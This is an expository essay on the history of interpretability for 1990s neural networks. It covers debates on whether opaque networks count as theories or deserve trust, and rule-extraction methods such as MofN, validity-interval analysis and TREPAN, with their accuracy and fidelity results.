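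Green later put the objection more bluntly in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, observing that every part of an ordinary theory has a job. A model of grammar includes a rule for attaching nouns because without it the nouns would not be attached and the sentences would be ungrammatical. But if someone asks why a network includes unit 123, the likely answer is "No reason in particular." Green imagined a historian who simulates political revolutions with a network that has 72 hidden units. The simulation works beautifully, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions and can't conclude that they have 72 components. The simulation would add to knowledge only if someone could interpret what happened inside the network.

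Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, answered this kind of objection five years before Green raised it. He argued that researchers can use a network to implement a theory they already have, which makes it a kind of statistical tool for analysing complicated data. They can also treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains, and use these to explain behaviour as well as describe it. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, adds that for Seidenberg the theory lay in these principles and not in the units or weights. The 1989 reading model came with claims that anyone could state and dispute: that the mind has no separate entry for each word, that one process handles both regular and irregular words, and that the effect of a word's frequency is linked to how consistently its spelling maps to sound. Some of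 these claims came before the modelling and others emerged from it.

Goldsmith replied that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place. He argued that scientists put forward theories and that networks help them do it. His best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. Hinton and Shallice had reproduced this mixture of errors in 1991 by damaging a trained network. Plaut and Shallice then varied the number of units, the connections between them, the training procedure and other parts of the design, and the same mixture of errors kept appearing. In every version, the units had learned to settle into stable patterns, one for each familiar meaning. Plaut and Shallice could therefore explain the errors without saying what any single unit stood for.

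McCloskey's argument holds for a single trained network that nobody has analysed. The network's success shows that some arrangement of weights can do the task, which is useful if others have called the task impossible. But a psychologist cannot state what that arrangement is. Seidenberg's reply holds when researchers have general principles to test, or compare enough networks to separate what matters from what happened by chance. They can then pass on an idea, such as the stable patterns, that others can use without the network.

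Even a network that psychologists understood completely might not read as people do. Coltheart pointed out that a task usually has several solutions, and that backpropagation, which starts from random weights, need not arrive at the human one. He preferred models whose functional architecture a psychologist had designed in advance. Modellers who let their networks learn would have to find predictions on which the rival theories disagreed and test them on human readers.

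## 1993 to 1998: the arguments against opaque networks

Towell and Shavlik wanted to use networks to correct existing knowledge, such as biologists' rules for recognising promoters. This takes three steps: building the rules into a network, training it on examples to adjust them, and extracting the corrected rules. If the last step fails, the biologists have a better promoter detector but still don't know what was wrong with their rules. Towell and Shavlik said people had rarely used networks this way because it required all three steps.

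They described the general problem in 1993. Working out exactly why a trained network makes a particular decision is "a daunting task", and without understandable decisions it is hard to be confident that the network will be reliable on real-world problems. The results of training are also difficult to transfer to other networks, although Pratt and colleagues had made this easier in 1991. Transferring them directly to other kinds of learning systems, they wrote, is "all but impossible".

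They compared a trained network to the seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat, who wrote in the margin of a book that he had a wonderful proof of what became his last theorem, but no room to write it down. Nobody published a correct proof until 1995. Fermat at least stated his theorem, but the promoter network labels one sequence after another without ever stating the general pattern. However, anyone with labelled examples can check how often a network is right, which is more than readers could do with Fermat's claim to have a proof.

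### Why people wanted readable models

Mark Craven, a student of Shavlik's, gave a fuller list of reasons in 1996, naming five benefits of a model that people can inspect and understand.

Craven called his first reason validation. Users often want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they have confidence in it, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis, where the system "occupies a position of trust". This is a mild form of the trust claim. His second reason, discovery, includes the transfer claim as it applies to people. A learning program may find relationships in the data whose importance nobody had recognised, and people can examine them only if they can read the model. His third reason was explanation, by which he meant accounting for individual classifications.

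He also thought that readable models would help people build better ones. Someone who understands a model may see a better way to represent the examples, such as adding the third input that makes exclusive-or easy. His last reason was refinement. When training changes a set of rules, people need to be able to tell what changed, a problem Towell and Shavlik had faced with the promoter rules.

These purposes need different kinds of explanation. A correct new rule about promoters is a discovery for a biologist whether or not the network itself used it. Validation requires rules that the network does follow, because a sensible rule that it doesn't follow gives no reason to trust it. The purposes also require different amounts of detail. A person checking for gross errors may need only a rough account of what the network depends on, while a biologist correcting a rule needs the exact conditions.

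Craven treated flexibility as a separate advantage. People can take a flexible model apart and use it for purposes other than its original task. They might reuse part of it to learn a related task faster, or translate it into a query language to search a database. They might also need to edit it, as in Craven's example of a program by Mitchell and colleagues that managed a person's calendar. Because the patterns it had to learn changed over time, its designers chose learning methods that produced separate rules for particular situations, so that they could measure how well each rule performed and replace outdated ones. A network has no such separate rules, since a single weight may affect its answers in many situations.

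By the late 1990s there were enough methods for making networks readable that researchers had begun to classify them. *The truth is in there* (1997) makes the same distinction as Craven between explaining one decision and explaining everything a network has learned. In *Truth will come to light* (1998), Tickle, Andrews and colleagues extended a classification that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had proposed in 1995. They thought the field, until recently "a disparate collection of empirical results", still needed a consistent theoretical basis.

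### From opacity to doubt

The papers of the 1990s usually moved from "nobody can understand this network" to "nobody can be confident in it" in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument might run:

1. People should rely on a network only if they have good grounds to expect right answers on the cases it will meet.
2. Test results alone do not provide those grounds, because new cases may differ from the test cases.
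3. Understanding how the network reaches its answers would provide what is missing.
4. Nobody can gain that understanding from an opaque network.
5. People should therefore not be confident in an opaque network.

Few people would dispute the first step, but the second depends on what a test can establish. Researchers usually test a network on cases held out of training. In Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, for example, one task was to detect heart disease in 303 patients from a Cleveland data set. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. On average, the networks classified 84.5% of the held-out patients correctly.

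If a network gets a share *a* of *n* independent test cases right, the standard error of that share is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

For the heart patients this comes to about 2 percentage points, so the true accuracy on similar patients is probably between about 80% and 89%. The range is approximate, partly because 84.5% is the average for ten separately trained networks, not the score of a single network that a hospital might install. It is still good evidence, and obtaining it did not require understanding the networks.

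Accuracy on held-out cases is evidence only about similar patients. Craven points out that infinitely many models can account for any fixed set of training examples, and two models that agree on every test case may disagree elsewhere. Suppose a network diagnoses heart disease mainly from whether a doctor has ordered an expensive scan. Doctors at the clinic that supplied the records ordered the scan for nearly everyone who turned out to be ill and for almost nobody else, so the network gets 95% of the held-out cases right. At a second clinic, where every patient is scanned, the network classifies everyone as ill. If 30% of those patients are ill, it is right only 30% of the time.

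Testing the network on more patients from the first clinic would not have revealed the fault, because the scan predicts illness in those patients too. But a doctor could have spotted it immediately in a decision tree whose first split was whether anyone had ordered a scan. Researchers in the 1990s found a real problem of this kind in data on pneumonia patients.

Testing the network on patients from the second clinic could also have revealed the fault, but someone would have had to think of doing so. A readable model lets readers see which inputs matter and so work out which changes in the world might cause trouble, but only if they know enough about the world. Someone who didn't know that clinics differ in whom they scan might have found the tree sensible.

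The third step is too strong because understanding is only one way to make up for the limits of a test. A hospital could also test the network on its own patients before using it, and keep checking its answers against later diagnoses. Sometimes measured performance is enough. If biologists are going to test every predicted promoter in the laboratory anyway, they need to know how many predictions will be wrong, and held-out accuracy gives them a good estimate. The trust claim is much stronger when mistakes can cause serious harm and the right answers arrive too late to prevent it.

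Understanding a model is also not enough to justify confidence in it. The biologists' original promoter rules were readable, but they missed every promoter. The doctor who reads the tree about scans should trust it less afterwards. The most defensible version of the trust claim is therefore that people who cannot see how a model works are less likely to notice when their confidence is misplaced, not that explanations should make people more confident.

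### Doctors cannot fully explain themselves either

It might seem unfair to reject a neural network for being opaque when people rely on human experts whose brains nobody can read. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. In his comprehensibility postulate, Michalski nevertheless made the human expert the standard for what learning programs should produce.

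If people can reasonably trust a doctor who can't fully explain a diagnosis, then reasonable trust doesn't require a full explanation. But patients have grounds for trusting a doctor besides her record of correct diagnoses. She trained and passed exams at medical school, and her colleagues know from experience how doctors tend to go wrong. She can usually say what she noticed, even if she can't say why it matters, and can answer questions about it.

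A doctor can also recognise that circumstances have changed. If she moved to the second clinic, she would soon realise that a scan no longer meant a colleague suspected heart disease, because she knows why doctors order scans. The network has only the inputs its designers chose, and would give an answer for any combination of them, even one unlike anything in its training examples.

A weakness of this reply is that an expert's stated reasons may be after-the-fact rationales, as Clancey came to regard the justifications for MYCIN's rules. Some of the confidence that experts inspire by explaining themselves may therefore be undeserved. The case for trusting experts more than networks rests mainly on the experts' wider knowledge and on other people's experience with them. People could gain some of that experience with a network through long use, even if it remained opaque.

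### A fact about users or a judgement about evidence

Towell and Shavlik wrote that it is "hard to be confident" in an opaque network. They could have meant that people do not feel confident, or that the evidence does not justify confidence. Surveys and experiments can test the first claim. The second is a judgement about what counts as good evidence, and it could be correct even if every user felt confident.

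Craven states that users often want to know how a system reaches its decisions, and the physicians' answers in Teach and Shortliffe's survey support this. Craven and Shavlik make a stronger claim, that designers and users "must understand" how a system arrives at its decisions to be confident in its performance. This is doubtful as psychology, since people are often confident in things they don't understand. It also overstates what justified confidence requires, because a good test result supports some confidence even in a system that nobody understands.

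Researchers sometimes pointed instead to how little people used networks. *The truth is in there* calls the lack of explanations "a recognized impediment" to wider use. Low use on its own is weak evidence that opacity makes people distrust a system, because people may avoid a system for many reasons. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik wrote that networks were rare in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, both because people usually could not understand the trained networks and because many training methods were too slow for very large data sets. Physicians never used MYCIN routinely, even though it explained its advice.

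If people readily trusted opaque networks, the claim about users would be false, but the warning about evidence would become more urgent, because more people would rely on networks whose faults they could not see.

### Whether networks have to be opaque

Most researchers in this field hoped to overturn the fourth step in the argument, that nobody can gain understanding from an opaque network. Thrun (1995) called low comprehensibility an "obvious deficiency" of the way networks represent what they learn, but regarded rule extraction as a promising way to overcome it. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, attributed this opacity to the lack of a proper technique for explaining a network's predictions, and offered one. They saw opacity as a limitation of research at the time, not a permanent property of networks.

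If so, the trust claim was a reason to develop methods for interpreting networks, not to give up on them. The explanation would still have to be true of the network. Towell and Shavlik admitted that unless the rules copied every unit and link exactly, there was no way to limit the kinds of differences that might arise between them and a reasonably complex network. The rules could leave out conditions under which the network gave an answer, or include conditions under which it did not.

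This matters most for the trust claim. Suppose a hospital extracts rules from a network, finds them medically sound, and goes on using the network. Checking the rules justifies confidence in the network only where the two agree. The hospital could use the rules instead and accept any accuracy lost in extracting them. Three decades later, Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, was still studying how hard it is to verify that a set of rules applies to a network, that the rules do not contradict one another, and that they determine the output for every input.

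### From opacity to knowledge that nobody can pass on

Baron had linked the two complaints in his 1994 survey, but the transfer claim needs a somewhat different argument from the trust claim:

1. What a network has learned lies in its weights.
2. The weights are useful only as parts of that network.
3. Nobody can turn them into rules or ordinary language by reading them.
4. Nobody can therefore readily pass on what the network has learned.

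The claim that what a network learns is hard to transfer needs qualifying when it is applied to machines. Copying a whole network to another computer is trivial, and the copy performs exactly as well as the original, whereas no human expert can pass on a skill so completely. The difficulty Towell and Shavlik described was in moving the results of training into a different network or another kind of program. Pratt and colleagues had already made some progress on transfer between networks. This part of the complaint has held up least well, because engineers now routinely adapt a trained network to a new task without being able to read its weights.

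Opacity was only part of the reason for the difficulty. Craven distinguished comprehensibility from flexibility, and a representation can have one without the other. When a machine is to use the knowledge, the form of that knowledge matters more than whether a person can understand it. A program could edit or query a list of 50,000 simple rules, though no person could take in the whole list. A network small enough to understand, like the one for exclusive-or, might still be useless to a database that accepts only written conditions.

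The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because anyone who has the network can learn from it without reading the weights, by giving it new cases and studying its answers. Craven and Shavlik used this method to build a decision tree. Their program used the network only to get answers, and considered at least 1,000 cases, both training examples and ones it had made up, before choosing each test in the tree.

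On the heart data, the trees taught in this way were right for 81.8% of held-out patients, compared with 71.0% for trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the patients' records. The method had therefore transferred much of what the network had learned to a different kind of system without anyone interpreting its weights. Two years earlier, Towell and Shavlik had written that such a transfer was all but impossible to make directly. The new result did not strictly contradict them, since the transfer used the network's answers, but it made their complaint much weaker. On the promoter data, the taught trees also did better than the standard ones, at 87.6% against 84.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

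A person cannot study thousands of made-up cases before settling on each part of a rule. Outputs alone may be enough for a simple pattern. Four outputs fully specify exclusive-or, and someone who saw the symmetry network's answers to all 64 possible strings might guess what it was detecting. For a stretch of DNA with 57 positions, the obvious method of changing one letter at a time could lead an experimenter who tried only one starting sequence to infer a false rule. When inputs interact, as they do in exclusive-or, the effect of a change depends on the starting point. Testing for interactions would mean varying positions together, and there are 1,596 pairs and many more groups of three.

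People can also learn something from a network's success alone. If it identifies promoters accurately from 57 letters, those letters must contain most of the information needed to identify them. Biologists then know that there is a pattern worth looking for, but not what the pattern is.

The transfer claim is therefore strongest for discovery, where a person wants to learn a general pattern that involves many interacting inputs. This also explains why opacity was such a handicap in data mining, where, as Craven and Shavlik note, the main purpose is to gain insight into the data. An accurate network that nobody can learn from may be very useful for steering a vehicle, but it does little for someone who trained it only to understand the data.

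### Using a readable method instead

Craven explained why people who value readable models might still use networks instead of decision trees. He argued that every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it can represent only some patterns and is more likely to learn some of those than others. No bias suits every problem, and for some problems networks have a better one than the readable methods do.

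Sometimes the readable methods of the time could hardly be applied. One of Craven's examples is Q-learning, in which a program learns from occasional rewards which action to take in each situation. Q-learning needs a model that produces continuous values and can change after every example, and few if any rule-learning or tree-learning programs met both requirements. Another example is prediction over time, where a recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step and so can carry forward features derived from earlier inputs. Few if any of the readable methods could do this.

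On other problems, both kinds of method work but networks are more accurate. Craven and Shavlik compared networks with trees from C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a program whose trees can include tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The table shows the percentage of held-out cases each method got right.

| Task | Examples | Networks | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
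| Promoters | 468 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |

The networks were more accurate on all four tasks, and the differences were statistically significant, but their size varied widely. On the heart data, the networks classified about 41 more of the 303 patients correctly than C4.5 did. On the voting data, the gap was only 3 percentage points, and Craven and Shavlik had removed one input feature to make that task harder. They were interested in problems on which networks do better, so these results do not show how common such problems are.

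The results also don't show that accuracy and readability must conflict. On the heart data, the trees learned from the networks closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the networks. They also had fewer tests than the C4.5 trees, although some of those tests were more complicated. So a fairly small and accurate tree existed, but C4.5 had not found it from the records alone. On the other three tasks, the trees learned from the networks closed between about three tenths and just over half of the gap, so using a readable form may have reduced accuracy more there.

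Craven and Shavlik also described a way to get some of both by training simple networks from the start. One of Craven's programs built networks with no hidden units and relatively few connections. Such a network can be easy to read because each weight links an input with a known meaning directly to the output. Its designer would still have to supply any combinations of inputs that mattered.

The heart results showed unusually clearly how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing a readable C4.5 tree over an ordinary network. The tree would misclassify about 88 of the 303 patients, and the network about 47. A doctor could trace the path that led to each of the tree's mistakes, but nobody could explain the network's. For anyone who only wanted correct diagnoses, the network was plainly the better choice on patients like those in Cleveland. But its 84.5% accuracy was no longer a guide for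 patients who differed from them in some way that nobody had thought to test, and there a doctor would have had a better chance of spotting trouble in the tree.

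## 1988 to 1999: extracting rules from trained networks

Based on the heart-disease results, a doctor had to choose between an accurate network and a readable tree. Researchers hoped to avoid that choice by extracting rules or a tree from the network itself. Gallant's MACIE had produced such rules one at a time to explain single conclusions, while later methods aimed to describe the whole network.

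Craven illustrates the task with a single unit. It has five inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it outputs 1 if the total is above 0. Three rules describe it completely. The output is 1 if

- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on;
- x₁ and x₂ are on and x₅ is off; or
- x₁ and x₃ are on and x₅ is off.

The rule about x₁, x₂ and x₅ holds because x₁ and x₂ bring the total to 1, and neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower it. The rule is also as general as possible, since without the condition on x₅ the total could fall to −3.

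A program could find these rules by trying every candidate. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ candidates for n inputs. Five inputs give 243 candidates, 15 give about 14 million, and 57 give more than 10²⁷. The methods of the 1990s differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

### Searching for sets of weights

Saito and Nakano published one of the earliest methods in 1988, for a network that made medical diagnoses. They kept the search small by limiting how many conditions a rule could have. According to Craven, their program tested a rule by switching on the inputs the rule required to be on, leaving the rest off, and checking that the network gave the right class. It then switched on the inputs the rule required to be off and checked that the class changed.

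This test could accept a false rule. Suppose a network outputs "ill" only if x₁ is on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all off, but the program allows only two "off" conditions per rule. It will accept the rule "ill if x₁ is on and x₂ and x₃ are off" because it never tests the rule with x₄ on. The limit also failed to keep the list of rules short. Towell and Shavlik note that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs, even with at most four conditions per rule.

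Looking at one unit at a time reduces the work. If incoming activations are never negative, an input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, and one with a negative weight can only hinder it. The sign of the weight therefore determines whether a rule could usefully require that input to be on or off, which reduces the number of candidate rules from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. Fu used this kind of search in 1991, and Towell and Shavlik wrote a similar program, SUBSET, to compare with their own method.

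SUBSET assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, so a connection carries either its whole weight or nothing. It treats the bias as a threshold that the sum of the incoming weights must exceed. For each hidden and output unit, the program looks for sets of positive weights that add up to more than the threshold. For each positive set, it then looks for sets of negative weights large enough to cancel the excess. The resulting rule is that the unit is on if every input in the positive set is on and no negative set has all its inputs on.

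The number of sets doubles with every extra connection. A unit with 20 connections has about a million sets, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Towell and Shavlik therefore capped the number of rules that SUBSET could find for each unit. Even so, it extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter networks, compared with the biologists' original 14 rules. On a second task, finding the splice junctions where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of its genetic message, it extracted an average of 364 rules with 1,072 conditions. The rules were also significantly less accurate than the networks on both tasks.

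Many of these rules repeated one simple pattern. Suppose a unit has inputs B, C and D with weights of 2, an input E with a weight of −2, and a threshold of 3. SUBSET would produce four rules for when the unit turns on: B, C and D are on; B and C are on and E is off; B and D are on and E is off; C and D are on and E is off. A person would more easily understand a single rule, that at least three of these four conditions are true: B is on, C is on, D is on, E is off.

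### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Towell and Shavlik designed MofN, their own method, to find statements of this kind directly. It treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so that a rule only has to count how many of them are on. The method has six steps:

1. Sort the connections into each hidden and output unit into groups with similar weights.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
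3. Delete the groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier changes may have altered when the unit switches on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted count with rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

In one example, a unit has four connections with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. If only one of the three heavy inputs is on, the total is at most 10.5, even with all four light inputs on. If two heavy inputs are on, the total is at least 12.2. The threshold lies between these values, so the light inputs never affect whether the unit activates. The program deletes their connections and reduces the unit to the rule "at least two of these three inputs are on".

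The last step takes more work if two groups survive. Suppose A is on if

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z)

Two conditions from B, C, D and E give 10.2, which is enough without any help. One gives 5.1, and adding one of X, Y and Z brings the total only to 8.6, while adding two brings it to 12.1. If none of B, C, D and E is true, all of X, Y and Z together give 10.5. So the program writes three rules:

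- A if at least 2 of B, C, D, E
- A if at least 1 of B, C, D, E and at least 2 of X, Y, Z
- A if X, Y and Z

Without counting, A would need 19 rules: six for the pairs from B, C, D and E, twelve for the mixtures, and one for X, Y and Z. If the counting form would still need more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

MofN produced nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. One of them accepts a "minus 35" site if at least three of five particular letters are in place, whereas the biologists' rules had required every listed letter to match. Towell and Shavlik suggest that counting suits this problem because a protein and the DNA can form hydrogen bonds at several places, and it may be enough for some of them to form. The extracted rules also dropped the original rules' requirement about the DNA's conformation. However, several still contained weighted sums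 with negative terms, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky".

On new promoter sequences, these rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from three programs that learned or revised rules without a network. They were not significantly less accurate than the networks. On splice junctions, two of the programs without a network did just as well, so there was less reason to train a network and extract rules from it.

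Towell and Shavlik also tried the MONKS problems, for which the correct rules are known, unlike those for promoters. These problems describe 432 imaginary robots by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In one problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. They built faulty versions of this rule into networks, trained the networks on examples, and extracted rules from them. For four of the five kinds of fault, MofN recovered the correct rule exactly, and for the other it added some useless conditions. In one case, SUBSET never recovered a correct set of rules, although the network reliably learned the class from half of the robots.

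### Agreement with the network

A set of rules can be accurate without describing the network it came from. Towell and Shavlik therefore also measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. They considered fidelity important for anyone who wants to use the rules to understand a network or pass on its knowledge. They measured it on training examples and reported it separately for cases the network got right and cases it got wrong.

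| Task | Method | Agreement overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The last row is slightly inconsistent, since the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the gap between 98% and 10% is far too wide for this to matter.)

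The overall figures are high mainly because the network was usually right, and any accurate set of rules will agree with it on those cases. Someone who reads the rules to find out where the network goes wrong needs the last column. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so the MofN rules were correct whenever they disagreed with a mistaken network, which happened for about 90% of its mistakes. That made them a poor guide to the network's faults. A biologist could check every rule, find nothing wrong, and still not know why the network had misclassified a sequence.

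How MofN deletes connections helps to explain this. One of its tests keeps a group of connections only if the network needs that group to classify some training example correctly. Connections that only cause mistakes fail the test, so MofN leaves them out of the rules. Towell and Shavlik considered this an advantage because such connections often reflect accidents of the training data. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), they had even found that promoter rules made fewer errors than the networks they came from. The rules lost that advantage when Towell and Shavlik changed the training so that the networks fitted such accidents less closely.

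A disagreement between the rules and the network could still be a useful warning that the network is wrong. Judging by the splice-junction figures, the networks got about 31 of every 1,000 training examples wrong. The MofN rules would disagree with the network on about 21 of those 31, and on about 48 of the 969 it got right. A person who checked only these 70 or so examples would find about two thirds of the network's errors. But this check doesn't require reading the rules, and any other classifier with different weaknesses could serve the same purpose. The figures might also be worse for new cases.

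The results weaken the case for rule extraction more as a way to judge whether to trust a network than as a way to learn from it, because a biologist who only wants to learn about promoters doesn't need the rules to reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Proving that a rule holds

MofN works on networks built from rules, whose units have names and whose weights start out in groups. It also depends on the units keeping their meanings during training. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun presented validity-interval analysis, a method for ordinary networks, in which a single hidden unit may not stand for anything. It can prove that a rule relating inputs to outputs holds for a network, whatever the hidden units mean.

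The program proves a rule by contradiction. Each unit has an interval, from the lowest activation it could have to the highest. The rule's conditions set the intervals of the inputs, and the output's interval contains only values that would break the rule. The program then narrows the intervals, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If no value remains for some unit, no input that meets the conditions can break the rule.

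An exclusive-or network with sigmoid units, weights of 10 and −10, and biases of −5, −15 and −5 can be proved to follow the rule "if x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at most 0.1, the output is above 0.5". Under the rule's conditions, the sum of the inputs lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The net input to h₁ is therefore at least 4, so h₁ is at least 0.982, and the net input to h₂ is at most −4, so h₂ is at most 0.018. If the output were 0.5 or less, its net input, 10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5, would be at most 0, and h₂ would have to be at least h₁ − 0.5, or 0.482. This contradicts the upper bound of 0.018, so the rule must hold. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, more than any amount of testing could check.

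In a larger network, each limit depends on many units at once. Thrun calculated the limits with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Gallant had also tested rules with intervals, but his procedure worked only forwards. Craven notes that working in both directions gives narrower intervals and so confirms some rules that Gallant's procedure would miss.

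The program can still fail to prove a true rule if the rule holds only because of a link between hidden units. It treats each unit in a hidden layer as if it could take any value in its interval, regardless of the others' values. In the exclusive-or network, for example, h₂ is on only when h₁ is on too, but the intervals alone allow h₂ to be on while h₁ is off.

The program also needs rules to test. In Thrun's main experiment, the network predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints, and a setting of the angles was safe if the tip of the arm stayed above the table. Thrun's program started from one safe setting, for which the network's answer was easy to confirm, with an upper and a lower limit on each of five joints. It widened these limits a little at a time for as long as it could still prove the rule, and was able to remove eight of the ten. The resulting rule was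 that the arm is safe if one joint is at no more than 90.5° and another at no more than 27.3°. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible settings.

Few rules were that general. The table shows how much of the space the program covered as it added rules for safe and unsafe settings.

| Rules extracted | Share of settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

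Each rule covers a box in the space of joint angles, but the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved. The program needs ever smaller boxes to fill the gaps along the boundary, and no finite number would fill them completely. In those gaps the tip is close to the table, and this is where an operator most needs to know what the network will predict.

Thrun's rules are better than MofN's for finding a network's faults because they are proved to match the network's behavior, including its mistakes. If the network wrongly predicted that the arm would clear the table in some range of positions, the program could prove a rule that those positions were safe, and an engineer who knew the arm could see that the rule was wrong. However, the engineer might not find that rule among 10,000 others.

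### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN builds decision trees from a trained network's answers. It treats describing the network as a problem of learning from examples, which the network labels.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answer for each training example with the network's answer, because the tree is meant to describe the network. It then builds a decision tree from the top down. In an ordinary tree-learning program, each test divides the examples into smaller groups, so the program may have only a handful left for choosing the lowest tests. TREPAN avoids this by adding made-up cases. In the experiments for Craven's thesis, it used at least 10,000 cases to choose each test.

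The made-up cases must satisfy the tests higher up the tree. Within those limits, the program draws each feature at random, picking values about as often as they appear in the training data. Craven doubted that a short tree could match a network everywhere, so he wanted it to match where real cases were likely to fall.

To decide where to extend the tree, TREPAN calculates for the end of each branch N

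f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch and the tree is faithful for 90% of them, while 5% reach another and the tree is faithful for half. The values are 0.04 and 0.025, so the program extends the busier branch, even though the tree is more faithful there.

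The new test may require at least M of N conditions to hold. TREPAN begins with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It stops extending a branch when nearly all of the cases there belong to one class. In Craven and Shavlik's published version, this required about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases did. Users can also trade some fidelity for a smaller tree by limiting the number of tests, which the thesis capped at 31.

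Craven tested TREPAN on six tasks. Two of them, predicting which syllables to stress in English words and diagnosing faults on telephone lines, were not in the shorter paper. He measured accuracy and fidelity on cases held out of training, and some figures differ slightly from those in the shorter paper because he had changed the settings.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
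|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 11.2 |

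The difference in size is most striking in the telephone result, where the "network" was a committee of 20 networks with about 10,800 weights and biases in total. A tree with nine or ten tests gave the same answer as the committee in 89.3% of cases. TREPAN did less well on word stress, where an improved version of ID2-of-3, another tree-learning program, reached 85.3% by learning directly from the data. Craven attributed this largely to the size limit on TREPAN's trees.

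For the four tasks with only two classes, these figures also give a rough estimate of how many of a network's mistakes the tree shared. On the heart data, the tree and the network disagreed about 4.0% of patients, and the tree was 1.3 percentage points less accurate. The tree must therefore have been right and the network wrong for about 1.35% of patients. Since the network was wrong for about 15.5%, the tree repeated about 90% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives about 85% for the voting data and just under 60% for promoters and protein-coding DNA. The experiments are not directly comparable with those on MofN, which used different networks and training examples. But it makes sense that TREPAN would reproduce more mistakes, since it learns from the network's answers, right or wrong. Its trees are therefore better suited to checking a network, although they failed to reproduce about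 40% of the mistakes on two of the four tasks.

The made-up cases also affect what a tree reveals. In the imaginary clinic where doctors scanned nearly everyone who was ill and almost nobody else, the records would contain few healthy patients with a scan. TREPAN draws each feature separately and so ignores most of the connections between features. Craven saw this as a limitation, but it would help here, because the program would make up patients who had a scan but no other sign of illness, and the network's answers would show how much it relied on the scan. The fidelity score would not show this, because Craven measured fidelity on held-out records from the same source as the training data. A tree that matched the network on 96% of patients at one clinic might match it on far fewer at another.

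A low fidelity score can be misleading too. Craven extracted a tree from a network that predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with only one test agreed with the network about the direction on roughly 80% of days, and adding more tests hardly helped. Craven attributed this to the network's many predictions close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a rise into a fall. Yet over the 216 days used for evaluation, trading on the tree's predictions would have made about as much money as trading on the network's.

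### What makes one extraction better than another

The 1995 classification by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle comes from their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. According to Duch's summary in his lecture notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, the scheme's criteria for rule quality are accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency usually means that rules extracted after retraining the network classify new cases the same way as the old rules. Consistency matters for the transfer claim because a biologist who got a different account of promoters from each training run would not know which to believe.

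The scheme also classifies methods by how they use the network. Decompositional methods, such as SUBSET and MofN, analyse single units and then combine the results. TREPAN is called pedagogical because it uses only the network's outputs, treating the network as a teacher. Validity-interval analysis does not fit neatly into either group, because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs but the program needs the network's weights to prove them.

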